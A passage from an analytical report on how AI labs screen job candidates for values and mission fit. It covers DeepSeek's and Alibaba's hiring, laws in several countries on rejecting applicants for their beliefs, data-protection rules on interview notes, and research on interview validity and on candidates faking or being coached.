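*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, broadly supports Liang's claim that DeepSeek drew on local talent. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to trace the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had only ever worked or trained at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American institution at some point.

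Zegart and Johnston found less support for the claim that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced, concluding that they were "not so green after all". The median author had 249 citations, and the 31 people who had worked on all five papers had a median of 501. The median author on the system card (the safety and capability report) for OpenAI's o1 model had 338.

However, the study lists Liang among the researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, whereas Xinmin Weekly says he never studied abroad and ChinaTalk's translation describes his background as entirely local. OpenAlex most likely merged his record with that of someone with the same name. The study also lists Boston Children's Hospital as a current affiliation of a DeepSeek author, which may be the same kind of error. Such errors would make the workforce look more international than it is, and also more experienced,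 because a merged record credits one person with two people's publications. Both findings that count against Liang's story could therefore be exaggerated.

Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, compared with only ten of the 31 people in the core team. If the records are right, foreign experience is more common at the centre of DeepSeek's research than in the rest of the company, contrary to the impression Liang's interviews give. Neither version of the study measured the researchers' beliefs.

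### How DeepSeek's hiring changed in 2026

DeepSeek began recruiting on a much larger scale in June 2026. *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026) reported that the company wanted to "at least double the size of every department" and had opened 33 kinds of job. Its announcement promised newcomers the most important work and said that DeepSeek had "never sought geniuses", but it also included a post for people of any background with extraordinary talents who wanted to help create AGI, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek展開大規模招聘，擬將所有部門人手擴充至少一倍* (2026).

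The announcement also declared that "Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI" and invited applicants to sit in the front row and watch a new epoch begin. Google DeepMind's safety team also wants recruits who think AGI might come soon, but it wants them to be worried about it. None of the lines that Xu quotes from DeepSeek mentions danger. The wording is likely to discourage both people who think AGI is near and frightening and people who think it is fifty years off.

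Cui Tianyi, who leads the team that builds the software around DeepSeek's models, was recruiting publicly at about the same time. He said the company has no rule against hiring foreigners as long as they speak Chinese, according to UDN's *下一代AI人才需求是什麼*. The job description for engineers on his team prioritized technical skill and breadth and required no particular amount of experience.

In September DeepSeek opened about 150 more posts, this time for engineers with two to ten years' experience. None of them was a research job, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*. The newspaper is state-run and has reasons to promote a leading Chinese company, but the business outlet Yicai Global confirmed the numbers and the experience range in *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*. That range included engineers with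 nine years' experience, whom the supposed unwritten rule would have excluded in early 2025.

Global Times put DeepSeek's core team at about 150 in early 2025 and, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, its total headcount at more than 300 by the release of its V4 model in 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026), relaying a report by Ifeng, described the team as still expanding rapidly in late October. DeepSeek may still hire young, curious researchers, but it now wants experienced engineers to keep its heavily used service running.

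### Alibaba's values appraisals

Alibaba, the e-commerce group that develops the Qwen models, has a reputation for screening values far more formally than DeepSeek. According to long-standing accounts of its management, it has appraised staff partly on whether their conduct fits company values. It has also had trusted long-serving employees, whose Chinese nickname means roughly "scent officers", sit in on interviews to judge whether candidates suit the culture. Appraisals let managers observe behavior over a year rather than in a single interview, but they also give employees a reason to keep pretending to agree after they are hired.

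These accounts mostly describe Alibaba as a retail business. It is unclear how far they apply to Qwen's researchers today, so they appear in the table as background.

| Lab | What it screens for | How | What it seems to leave unscreened | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Exceptional achievement, urgency, initiative | Written statement, then interviews by technical staff | Ethics, views on AI risk | Promotional job pages |
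| Meta's superintelligence group | Reputation and past work at leading labs | Direct approach | Attachment to a mission, except through who refuses | Anonymous sources and a leaked memo |
| Safe Superintelligence | "Good character", unusual ability | Hours of vetting | Willingness to stay | One executive's account from 2024; he has since left |
| DeepSeek | Ability, passion, curiosity, shared unwritten values; since September 2026 also engineering experience | Unclear | Concern about AI risk | Older interviews in translation, and a leaked talk |
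| Alibaba | Fit with company values | Culture interviewers and appraisals | Unclear for AI researchers | Older accounts, mostly of its retail business |

### Ideology without a values interview

The best recent evidence about DeepSeek's shared beliefs is a talk by Liang that leaked in July 2026. Gelonghui, which published a Chinese transcript, warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Sinocism (2026) edited and published Claude's English translation of a text that another outlet had already lightly edited. Sources also disagree about the audience. *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t* (Royle, 2026) describes the talk as a session with staff, but Gelonghui's transcript opens with Liang welcoming investors. If he was speaking to investors, he had a strong incentive to describe his team as devoted and hard to poach.

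In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek has no organisation in the usual sense and that a vision holds it together. He says employees probably understand the vision differently but agree on the general direction. According to Liang, the first few dozen people did not join to get rich, but there were other temptations later, when the money at stake became very large.

Working hours are the most visible way to select people without asking about their beliefs. "996" is Chinese slang for working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. Royle notes that China outlawed it in 2021, but that tech founders still take pride in it and that Alibaba, Tencent and JD.com have all credited part of their success to it. Some Western investors now recommend it to start-ups. Such a schedule excludes many parents of small children. It probably also favours people who expect the next two years to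 decide everything over those who expect AI to develop over decades, because the first group has more reason to give up evenings and Saturdays.

Liang claims to do the opposite. He told his audience that DeepSeek generally avoids overtime, because research needs a relaxed atmosphere and the company attempts few things. He hopes that assigned work takes up no more than half of an employee's time. This approach also selects for certain people, since someone who likes clear instructions might be miserable with half the week unplanned. Liang's description may fit researchers better than other staff. Cui said his own team had a heavy workload and was badly short of people.

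It is less clear whether national purpose plays a part in DeepSeek's hiring. In 2024 Liang told Yu, in the interview that ChinaTalk translated, that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever and that China should contribute to innovation after decades of freeriding. This could be a strong reason to join for a talented graduate in Hangzhou who is tired of hearing that Chinese companies only copy American inventions. Yet nothing in the interview shows that DeepSeek asks candidates about patriotism, and its 2026 advert appealed to "humanity". A state AI fund put 1 billion yuan into the company's first outside funding round, according to Sinocism, but the round raised more than 50 billion, including 20 billion from Liang himself. A requirement to speak Chinese will keep the workforce largely Chinese regardless of staff's views about the nation.

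The evidence for a shared belief in open source is better. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. Liang said in 2024 that this was more a cultural act than a commercial one, and that it earned respect and attracted people. According to the leaked transcript, he went further and said that the vision itself requires open source and that he could not hold the team together without that vision. He also said that employees cheered in the company's group chat when DeepSeek cut the price of one model to a quarter of its original level.

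This conviction matters for safety because a lab cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Someone who believes that advanced models could help terrorists build weapons has a strong reason not to work for a company that gives such models away. ChinaTalk notes in its introduction to the interview that DeepSeek's mission statement does not mention safety, only unravelling the mystery of AGI "with curiosity". DeepSeek therefore probably has few employees who share the fears common at Anthropic, even if its interviewers never ask about them, though nobody has surveyed its staff.

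Loyalty to a founder can have the same effect, especially at a company with little else to offer yet. When Meta approached SSI, investors had valued the company at more than $30 billion, although eWeek noted that it had no product and no revenue. People who joined were mostly betting on Sutskever's judgement. At SpaceXAI, applicants who cannot stand Musk will rarely get as far as the statement of exceptional work. Those who remain may disagree about a great deal, but they have all decided that Musk is worth working for, and that may make them slower to conclude that he is wrong.

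In the transcript, Liang plays down his own authority, saying he can only push through what his staff already agree on and has very little influence over what they agree on. He calls keeping the team together the one company interest he cannot compromise on, and says the recent funding round made this easier because employees received valuable stock options. Sinocism's source pointed out that the round broke with his earlier principle of taking no outside money. Some early staff may have joined partly because of that principle, and it is unclear whether any left when he dropped it.

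## When is it lawful to reject a candidate for their beliefs?

In most of the United States, a private employer may reject a candidate for almost any belief, including a belief about AI. The constitutional right to free speech restricts the government, not private companies such as the frontier labs. Justice Richardson of the California Supreme Court wrote in a 1979 dissent that, under the traditional rule, an employer "can hire or fire whomever he pleases, with or without cause". Lawmakers have made exceptions for particular characteristics, such as race and religion, and a rejected candidate needs to fit one of them to challenge the rejection.

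Suppose an interviewer rejects Lena, the hypothetical security engineer from earlier sections, as "not mission-aligned". In most American states, it makes no legal difference whether he objects to her habit of taking the best-paid job or to her view of AI. It might in London, where an employer can freely reject people for choosing jobs for the pay but may have to defend rejecting them for a deeply held belief.

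### Religion under US federal law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with 15 or more staff from rejecting people because of their religion. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces it, interprets "religion" very broadly. *Section 12* (2021) of its compliance manual extends protection to beliefs that are new, that hardly anyone shares or that seem illogical to others, and to people with no religion.

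A belief can count as religious without involving a god. Under an EEOC regulation, 29 CFR 1605.1, reproduced in eCFR's *"Religious" nature of a practice or belief*, religious practices include "moral or ethical beliefs as to what is right and wrong" that a person sincerely holds with the strength of traditional religious views. The EEOC took this standard from two Supreme Court cases about men who refused military service, *United States v. Seeger* (1965) and *Welsh v. United States* (1970). An atheist who thinks that creating artificial minds is a grave wrong, and who has organised her life around that conviction, could at least argue that her belief is religious under this standard.

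Ordinary opinions about technology don't count as religious beliefs. The EEOC excludes social, political and economic philosophies, along with personal preferences. Courts have looked for a belief system that addresses ultimate questions, covers much of life and often has formal outward signs. A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 is a claim about engineering. The belief that AI could kill everyone concerns life and death, but people can hold it without a wider belief system.

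Strong feeling doesn't make a belief religious either. In the manual's example, Sylvia refuses to cover a tattoo of her favourite band's logo, saying the band is practically her religion. The EEOC would treat this as a preference. In *Friedman v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2002), a California appeal court held that a committed vegan's veganism was not a religious creed under state law. A hospital group had withdrawn his job offer after he refused a mumps vaccine grown in chicken embryos.

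The law can protect the same opinion when it is religious. A candidate might object to building humanlike minds because her church teaches that only God may create them. The lab could not reject her for being religious, and it would have to consider accommodating her objection. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Groff v. DeJoy*, an employer can refuse an accommodation only if granting it would substantially burden the business. The lab might easily keep her off one project, but it would have difficulty accommodating her if her job were to train the models she objects to.

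A lab would have a different problem if a court treated the lab's own mission as a religion. In *EEOC v. United Health Programs of America*, a federal court in New York ruled in 2016 that "Onionhead", a spiritual programme that managers had pressed on staff, was a religion under Title VII. Employees who resisted it could therefore sue. A mission statement about developing AI safely is very different from Onionhead, but managers who encouraged prayer-like rituals about the coming of AGI would be taking a legal and social risk.

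### Exceptions in California, New York, Washington and Seattle

California law matters most because Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters there. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code prohibits employers from having any "rule, regulation, or policy" that controls or tends to control employees' political activities or affiliations. Section 1102 prohibits them from using the threat of job loss to push employees towards or away from a political course of action.

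The leading case is *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph* (1979). The plaintiffs alleged that the telephone company would not hire "manifest" homosexuals or anyone referred by a gay rights organisation. A majority of the California Supreme Court held that the campaign for gay rights was political activity, which it defined as espousing a candidate or a cause and taking "some degree of action" to get others to accept it.

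Both sections mention only employees, so the judges also had to consider whether they cover applicants. In a footnote, they refused to read the law as letting employers hire only Republicans while forbidding them to fire Democrats.

On that definition, the law probably protects a candidate who testified for an AI safety bill or marched outside a lab's offices. It probably doesn't protect an engineer who privately expects AGI in 2060, because he has no cause to promote and has taken no action for one. A harder case is a candidate who tells the interviewer that governments should halt the training of frontier models but has never campaigned for it. She could cite *Opinion No. 85-404* (Van de Kamp and Kempsky, 1986), in which the state's Attorney General and his chief assistant thought it "quite improbable" that legislators had meant to protect openly expressed political views but not undeclared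 ones. However, the opinion was about sexual orientation, and an Attorney General's opinion does not bind the courts.

According to SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers, some courts require the claimant to identify an actual rule, regulation or policy. A lab that trains its interviewers to mark candidates down for their politics has such a policy, but a candidate rejected by one interviewer who dislikes activists may have no policy to identify.

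SHRM also describes a financial adviser who lost a federal appeal. His employer had let him run for a county board, then told him after he won to choose between the board and his job. It fired him when he refused, and the court accepted that the reason was not political. A lab could similarly argue that it rejected an activist because it could not trust him with its secrets, not because of his politics. That argument would be more convincing if he had leaked documents than if he had only protested.

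California's constitutional right to privacy may also limit what employers can ask applicants. In *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson* (1991), a state appeal court stopped the Target store chain from giving applicants an intrusive psychological test. The court reasoned that the right to privacy protects applicants from having to answer questions about their religious, sexual and other personal views (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The case settled while the state's highest court was reviewing it, so the ruling doesn't bind employers, though it shows how a court might decide a similar case.

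New York's protection is narrower. Labor Law section 201-d bars employers from refusing to hire someone for lawful political activities outside working hours, away from the employer's premises and without its equipment. The statute defines political activities as running for office, campaigning for a candidate, or raising funds for a candidate, party or political advocacy group. It would cover someone who raised money for a group opposed to AI regulation, but probably not someone who wrote blog posts about human extinction. The section also uses a broader term, "political matters", which includes legislation and regulation, but mainly to protect employees who refuse to attend their employer's meetings on politics or religion.

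The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act protects "political affiliation", which means belonging to or endorsing a political party. A lab hiring a lobbyist there cannot require candidates to be Democrats, but it can require them to share its position on exporting computer chips to China.

Seattle has the broadest wording of the four. Its Fair Employment Practices Ordinance protects "political ideology", which includes ideas about the purpose, conduct and functions of government, whether or not any party holds them. The Seattle Office for Civil Rights' *Seattle Enforcement Categories* explains that workers can file claims against employers located in the city or doing business there. Seattle Human Resources' *SHR Protected Classes* also lists political ideology as a protected characteristic for the city's own staff. The ordinance's definition fits the belief that governments should ban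 superintelligence well, but it doesn't cover the belief that superintelligence is ten years away, which has nothing to do with government.

### Neutral questions with unequal results

An employer can also discriminate without intending to. Suppose a lab asks every candidate whether they would be comfortable building machines that outperform people at everything, and rejects those who hesitate. If 60% of secular candidates pass and only 20% of devout ones do, the lab has excluded many religious people without asking about religion. American lawyers call this disparate impact, and Europeans call it indirect discrimination.

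A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three stages. The candidate must first show that a specific hiring practice caused unequal results between protected groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the candidate can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with less unequal results. A lab might struggle at the second stage if its own successful engineers varied widely in how comfortable they were with its mission.

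The federal government has largely stopped bringing these cases. The EEOC announced in September 2025 that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact, and Representative Scott, a Democrat, objected in a letter to the agency's chair. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on hiring tests rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to the Justice Department's summary, employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. That would make a values interview much easier to defend. The opinion focuses on race, but Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) points out that the same rules apply to religion, though claimants seldom use them there.

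The EEOC then sent a final rule to the White House for review on 16 October. The rule would withdraw the agency's guidance on how to justify hiring tests with unequal results. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) expected it to take effect in January 2027. The article also noted that the liability comes from Title VII, which neither the EEOC nor the Justice Department can repeal. Candidates can therefore still sue privately. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026) predicted that, in cases involving criminal records, the agency would keep issuing letters that let people sue, rather than pursuing their complaints itself.

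Enforcement now focuses more on intentional discrimination, including measures meant to help under-represented groups. AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes closer scrutiny of race- and sex-conscious hiring. If a lab's values interview rejected twice as many women as men, federal officials would probably not act on the imbalance, but they would be more likely to act if the lab tried to correct it by favouring women.

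### Britain's test for a protected belief

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the law protects a wider range of beliefs. The Equality Act 2010 covers any religious or philosophical belief, or the lack of one, and applies to job applicants. An employment tribunal accepted ethical veganism as a protected belief in *Casamitjana v League Against Cruel Sports* (2020), eighteen years after the California court refused to treat it as a creed.

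The usual test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, claimed that it had made him redundant because of his beliefs about climate change. He thought that the world was heading for catastrophe and that everyone had a duty to help prevent it. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify, and Mr Justice Burton set out five criteria:

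- The person must genuinely hold the belief.
- It must be a belief, as opposed to an opinion based on the information currently available.
- It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It must have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
- It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

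A candidate who believes that advanced AI may cause human extinction could use evidence from before the dispute, such as a career change or years of donations, to show that the belief is genuine.

The candidate would have the most trouble showing that her view is a belief rather than an opinion. In the earlier case of *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs*, a magistrate objected to placing children with same-sex couples because he thought there was too little research on how the children fared. The appeal tribunal treated this as an opinion about the evidence. People at AI labs often talk about risk in the same way. If the candidate puts the chance of extinction at 15% and says that one good experiment would halve it, her view sounds more like the magistrate's than Nicholson's.

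She could reply that Nicholson's belief also rested on science, which did not disqualify it. His belief included a moral duty, and hers would be more likely to be protected if she too believed in one, namely that we are all obliged to slow AI down because it may destroy humanity. The test may, rather perversely, give less protection to a candidate who adjusts her beliefs to the evidence than to one who no longer considers it.

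The remaining criteria are easier to meet. Human survival is a weighty subject. A tribunal would ask whether the belief was intelligible and reasonably coherent, not whether it was true. The published arguments for catastrophic risk are coherent enough, even if they are wrong.

The requirement that a belief be worthy of respect has excluded very little since *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021). Maya Forstater lost work at a think tank after saying publicly that sex is immutable, and the first tribunal held that her belief was not worthy of respect. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed, holding that the requirement excludes only extreme views, such as those akin to Nazism or totalitarianism. A fear of extinction would meet the requirement unless the candidate thought it justified violence against AI researchers.

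If a candidate believes that AI will not cause extinction simply because he finds the arguments unconvincing, his best legal argument is that the Act protects a lack of belief. Once a tribunal accepts the fear of extinction as a protected belief, a lab that rejects him for not sharing it risks losing a discrimination claim. If the fear is only an opinion, the Act does not protect his lack of it either.

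He could instead argue that his own view is a philosophical belief. He might easily prove that he is sincere, and his view is compatible with democracy. But "the risk is overblown" looks even more like an opinion based on current information than fear of the risk does, and it may not be cohesive or important enough to count. His case would be stronger if he held a broader conviction, such as that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that obstructing it is wrong. A lab in London that screened out both candidates could, in theory, face claims from both.

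If a belief qualifies for protection, an employer cannot defend direct discrimination by pointing to good business reasons. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), a school had dismissed Kristie Higgs, a pastoral assistant, over Facebook posts about sex education and gender. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may not dismiss someone just because it or others dislike a protected belief. It may act on an objectionable way of expressing the belief, but only if its response is proportionate. A lab could use similar reasoning to reject an applicant who had spent months calling its engineers murderers by name, but not one who had calmly told the interviewer that she feared extinction.

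The Equality Act also allows an employer to require a particular belief where the nature of the work makes that proportionate. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, which wants recruits who think AGI might come soon, would have a better case than most employers. But a sceptic might be perfectly able to test a model for dangerous behaviour, so the team would have to explain why competence and good faith were not enough. Requiring the office manager to share the belief would be very hard to defend.

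### The European Union, France and China

Directive 2000/78 requires every EU country to prohibit employment discrimination on grounds of religion or belief, including in selection criteria. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "belief" as covering philosophical convictions but not political opinions, though national laws often protect political opinions too. It is unclear how a belief about AI risk would be classified under the directive, much as it is under British law.

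An employer may still require a belief if holding it is a genuine and determining requirement of the job, the aim is legitimate and the requirement is proportionate. Organisations whose ethos is based on religion or belief have a separate exception, which is built around existing national practices and used mainly by churches. A commercial lab would find it hard to qualify for that exception, even if its staff often talked about the mission.

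The leading case on that exception is *Egenberger* (2018). Vera Egenberger, who belonged to no church, applied to a German Protestant welfare organisation for a temporary post writing a report on racial discrimination. The advert required church membership, and she didn't get an interview. The Court of Justice held that judges must be able to check whether such a requirement is objectively connected to the work, necessary and proportionate. A German court later ruled in her favour, but in 2025 Germany's Constitutional Court set that ruling aside because it gave too little weight to the church's autonomy. A lab has no such constitutional autonomy, so it would have to justify a belief requirement by its link to the work.

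France's Labour Code also limits what employers may ask. They may request information from candidates only to assess their ability to do the job, and the information must have a direct and necessary link to the job or to that assessment. The Code separately prohibits excluding candidates for their political opinions or religious convictions. An interviewer can ask a safety researcher how she would judge whether a model is dangerous, but it would be much harder to justify asking an accountant whether she worries about superintelligence.

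In November 2022 France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, held that a consultancy's dismissal of an employee was void because it was based partly on his exercise of freedom of expression. The consultancy, Cubik Partners, promoted "fun and pro" values, which in practice included social events with heavy drinking, and he had refused to join in. The case concerned an employee rather than a candidate, and a values interview is very different from a drinking event. But a French lab would be unwise to assume that publishing its values gives it the right to demand enthusiasm for them.

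China's protection is narrower. Its Employment Promotion Law names ethnicity, race, sex and religious belief, and has further provisions on disability, infectious disease and rural workers. It does not name political or philosophical opinion. The main list ends with "etc.", which courts have sometimes used to protect people on unlisted grounds. In 2019 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for an applicant whom a hotel company had rejected because she came from Henan province. Still, if DeepSeek rejected an engineer for thinking AI too dangerous to release openly, the engineer would probably have no claim.

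### Interview notes and AI transcripts

European law also governs what happens to a candidate's answers after the interview. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include data revealing political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs. Britain has kept almost the same rules. If an interviewer types that a candidate "thinks building AGI is morally wrong", the note may reveal a philosophical belief. A note that the candidate "wants a moratorium" reveals a political opinion, which these rules cover even though the Equality Act doesn't protect political opinions in hiring.

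An employer needs a legal basis for keeping any interview notes, and must also meet an exception if the notes contain special-category data. Explicit consent is one exception, but European regulators doubt that employers can usually rely on it, because applicants have an obvious reason to agree to whatever an employer asks. The simplest solution is to record how the candidate reasoned about a work problem and leave out their beliefs.

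AI transcription makes that more difficult. Anthropic tells candidates that it uses Claude to transcribe interviews and doesn't train Claude on their data. A human interviewer can decide not to write down that a candidate mentioned her church, but a transcript will include the remark, along with other unnecessary details. For European candidates, a lab would have to explain the transcription beforehand, limit who can read the text and delete it when no longer necessary. It would probably also need a formal assessment of the privacy risks, given the kind of questions in a values interview.

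The rules are stricter if AI evaluates candidates. The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and it sets tighter limits when those decisions use special-category data. Anthropic says it leaves hiring decisions to people, but a person's final approval may not be enough to avoid these restrictions. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when someone else relies on it heavily. If a model labelled a candidate "low mission alignment" and interviewers nearly always followed the label, a court could treat the labelling itself as an automated decision.

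Candidates also have a right to copies of their personal data, and the Court of Justice decided in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers can count as the candidate's personal data. A rejected applicant in London or Paris might therefore obtain the notes or transcript of her values interview. California privacy law also classes philosophical beliefs as sensitive information and gives applicants some rights to see their data.

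Such notes could be valuable evidence, because most rejected candidates don't know why they failed. The public accounts of lab interviews include no candidate who sued a lab in 2025 or 2026 over a rejection for their beliefs. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the EEOC keeps complaints confidential and employers often settle. A thorough search of court and tribunal records might find a case.

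### Five questions, from most to least risky

1. "Does your faith affect how you feel about building AI?" This invites the candidate to disclose her religion, which the law protects in every country discussed here. Asking is not automatically unlawful in the United States, but the question would be powerful evidence if the lab then rejected her.

2. "Have you ever campaigned for a pause in AI development?" Rejecting someone for saying yes could break the law in California, Seattle or France, and in New York if the campaigning took a form covered by the statute. In Europe the answer is also special-category data. A lab worried about conflicts of interest could ask whether the candidate has any current commitments that would interfere with the job.

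3. "Do you believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction?" The risk is low in most of the United States. In Britain it is real but hard to estimate, because it depends on whether a tribunal hears a belief or an opinion. The question is much easier to defend for a safety researcher than for a recruiter or an accountant.

4. "How would you feel if we gave up our AI ambitions for safety reasons and your shares became worthless?" This resembles the question that applicants described to Axios. It mainly tests motives, and no general rule protects a desire for money. The danger is that the candidate explains her feelings by talking about her religion or politics, and that the interviewer writes it all down.

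5. "A safety test gives an ambiguous result a week before launch. What would you do?" The question concerns the work itself, and people with very different beliefs about AI can answer it well. An interviewer could still create a problem by marking down a candidate who says she would report the company to a regulator, since whistleblower law may protect some of those reports.

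## Can an interview detect commitment to a mission?

Interviews are moderately good at predicting how well people will do a job, but there is little direct evidence that they can detect commitment to a mission. Job performance is fairly easy to study because managers regularly rate their staff. Commitment is harder to study because it shows mainly in situations that most employees rarely face, such as a rival's offer to double their pay or a manager's plan to release a model they think is unsafe.

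### What interview scores predict

Psychologists judge a hiring test by its validity, which is how well people's scores predict what they later do. They usually express validity as a correlation, where 0 means the scores predict nothing and 1 means they predict perfectly.

The validity of an interview depends heavily on its structure. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers mark the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is more like an ordinary conversation. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explained the results of their large review from the year before. They found an average validity of .42 for structured interviews, the highest of any hiring method they compared, and .19 for unstructured interviews.

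If interview scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a candidate who scores above the median in an interview with a validity of .42 has about a 64% chance of performing above the median. With a validity of .19, the chance is about 56%, compared with 50% for a candidate chosen by coin toss.

An influential 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter gave higher estimates, .51 and .38. Researchers often adjust validity estimates upwards because their samples leave out people who scored badly and weren't hired. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had adjusted too much. About 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the company had usually hired by some other method, so few low scorers were missing and the estimates needed only a small adjustment.

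Validity also varies widely around these averages. On the same estimates, about one structured interview in ten has a validity below .18, and about one unstructured interview in ten has no validity. Anthropic's culture interview probably falls between the two types, since interviewers get suggested questions but not a full script. Anthropic also describes its interviews for non-technical jobs as "conversational". The culture interview's validity may therefore be below .42.

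A bigger problem is that all these estimates are for overall job performance. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on the findings, points out that an interview is a method employers can use to measure almost any skill or trait. Its average validity therefore doesn't show what a particular interview detects. A lab's interviewers could be very good at recognising skilled engineers and still fail to recognise people who would give up money for safety.

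The same review covers integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty and reliability and might seem closer to what Anthropic wants. Their average validity, again for predicting job performance, is .31, but about one in ten falls below .05.

### Does fit predict anything useful?

Research on how well people's values match their organisation's (person–organisation fit) comes closer to the question. *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) combined the results of many earlier studies. Fit correlated .15 with job performance, .24 with turnover (whether people leave) and .31 with attitudes to work, such as job satisfaction. The turnover estimate is based on only eight samples, covering 2,476 people, while the estimate for attitudes is based on 109 samples.

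*Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) found the same general pattern in a broader review that also covered people's fit with their job, group and supervisor. People who fit an organisation tend to be more satisfied and more inclined to stay, but they aren't much better at their jobs.

Some of the link between shared values and job satisfaction may arise because people who enjoy their jobs decide that they share the company's values. An interviewer's impression after an hour's conversation could also easily predict less than a careful comparison of a person's values with the company's.

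A lab has some reason to expect that hiring for fit will help it keep people, but how long people stay is a poor measure of their commitment. An engineer may stay because her shares have not vested (become hers to keep), and one who cares deeply about safety may resign because the company has abandoned it. A lab that judged its interviews only by how long people stayed would count hiring the second engineer as a mistake.

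QIC-WD's *Umbrella Summary* (2022), a plain-language guide to this research, also describes "complementary" fit, in which a person supplies something the workplace lacks. A sceptic about AI risk might fit a safety team in this way by questioning assumptions that nobody else there doubts. Interviewers who look for people like themselves would miss this kind of fit.

### Faking and coaching

Candidates try to tell interviewers what they want to hear. In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (2007), Julia Levashina and Michael Campion counted polishing a true story, inventing one, flattering the interviewer and hiding one's faults as faking. Most of the students they surveyed admitted to some faking, though fewer admitted to the kinds closest to lying. They also found a link between faking and getting a second interview or a job offer.

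Candidates can now buy help preparing for frontier lab interviews. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that applicants to Anthropic were spending an average of $4,600 on private interview coaching. That average presumably covers only applicants who buy coaching. Some coaches supply material on likely questions, and others hold mock interviews. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that some candidates pay for mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies.

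Pelaez, in *Anthropic Culture Interview (questions and prep)* (2026), a guide for the coaching company IGotAnOffer, describes a cheaper option of three or four sessions for about $500. She claims a hundredfold return, because a job at a big technology company often pays at least $50,000 a year more. Aline Lerner, who founded the rival company interviewing.io, made a similar argument to Bloomberg, quoted by Axios, comparing a few thousand dollars of coaching with a $200,000 rise in salary. Both sell coaching, so their estimates deserve some suspicion. But if candidates believe them, those who care most about money have a strong reason to pay for coaching that helps them sound less motivated by it.

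*Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, which interviewing.io based on conversations with Anthropic engineers in 2026, recommends that candidates prepare with two essays by Dario Amodei, the company's 2023 statement of its views on safety, and at least one of Amodei's long podcast interviews. It advises them to choose past experiences with real ethical weight and to work out before the interview how they felt at the time. It also tells them to be sceptical and to raise any disagreements they have with Amodei.

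The same guide says rehearsed answers are tidy, complete and emotionally flat, whereas a genuine answer may start in the wrong place, include self-corrections and reveal real doubt. interviewing.io offers this as a reason not to memorise answers, but a candidate could also use it to make a rehearsed answer seem genuine. Pelaez similarly warns that seeming "too perfect" can count against people and that scripted stories can backfire, but she also recommends her own company's five-part framework for telling stories.

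Such guides are weak evidence of what Anthropic rewards, because their publishers profit when the interview seems difficult and mysterious, but they are much better evidence of what candidates have learned to do. If hundreds of applicants have read that they should disagree with something, an interviewer learns less from a thoughtful disagreement than she would have in 2021.

Preparation doesn't always make an interview less accurate, though. A shy engineer who once risked her job over a safety problem may tell the story badly the first time, and a coach who helps her tell it well makes the interview fairer. Some applicants may read Amodei's essays to pass an interview and find that they agree with him.

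### Past conduct or imagined sacrifice?

Answers about past conduct are probably harder to fake than answers to hypothetical questions, as Levashina and Campion found in an experiment. Lena, the invented security engineer who takes whichever job pays best, could learn a good answer to the question about Anthropic's stock falling to zero in an afternoon. Nobody can check whether she means it, because the stock hasn't collapsed. To describe a time when she gave something up for a principle, she needs either a real event or a lie that will hold up under questioning.

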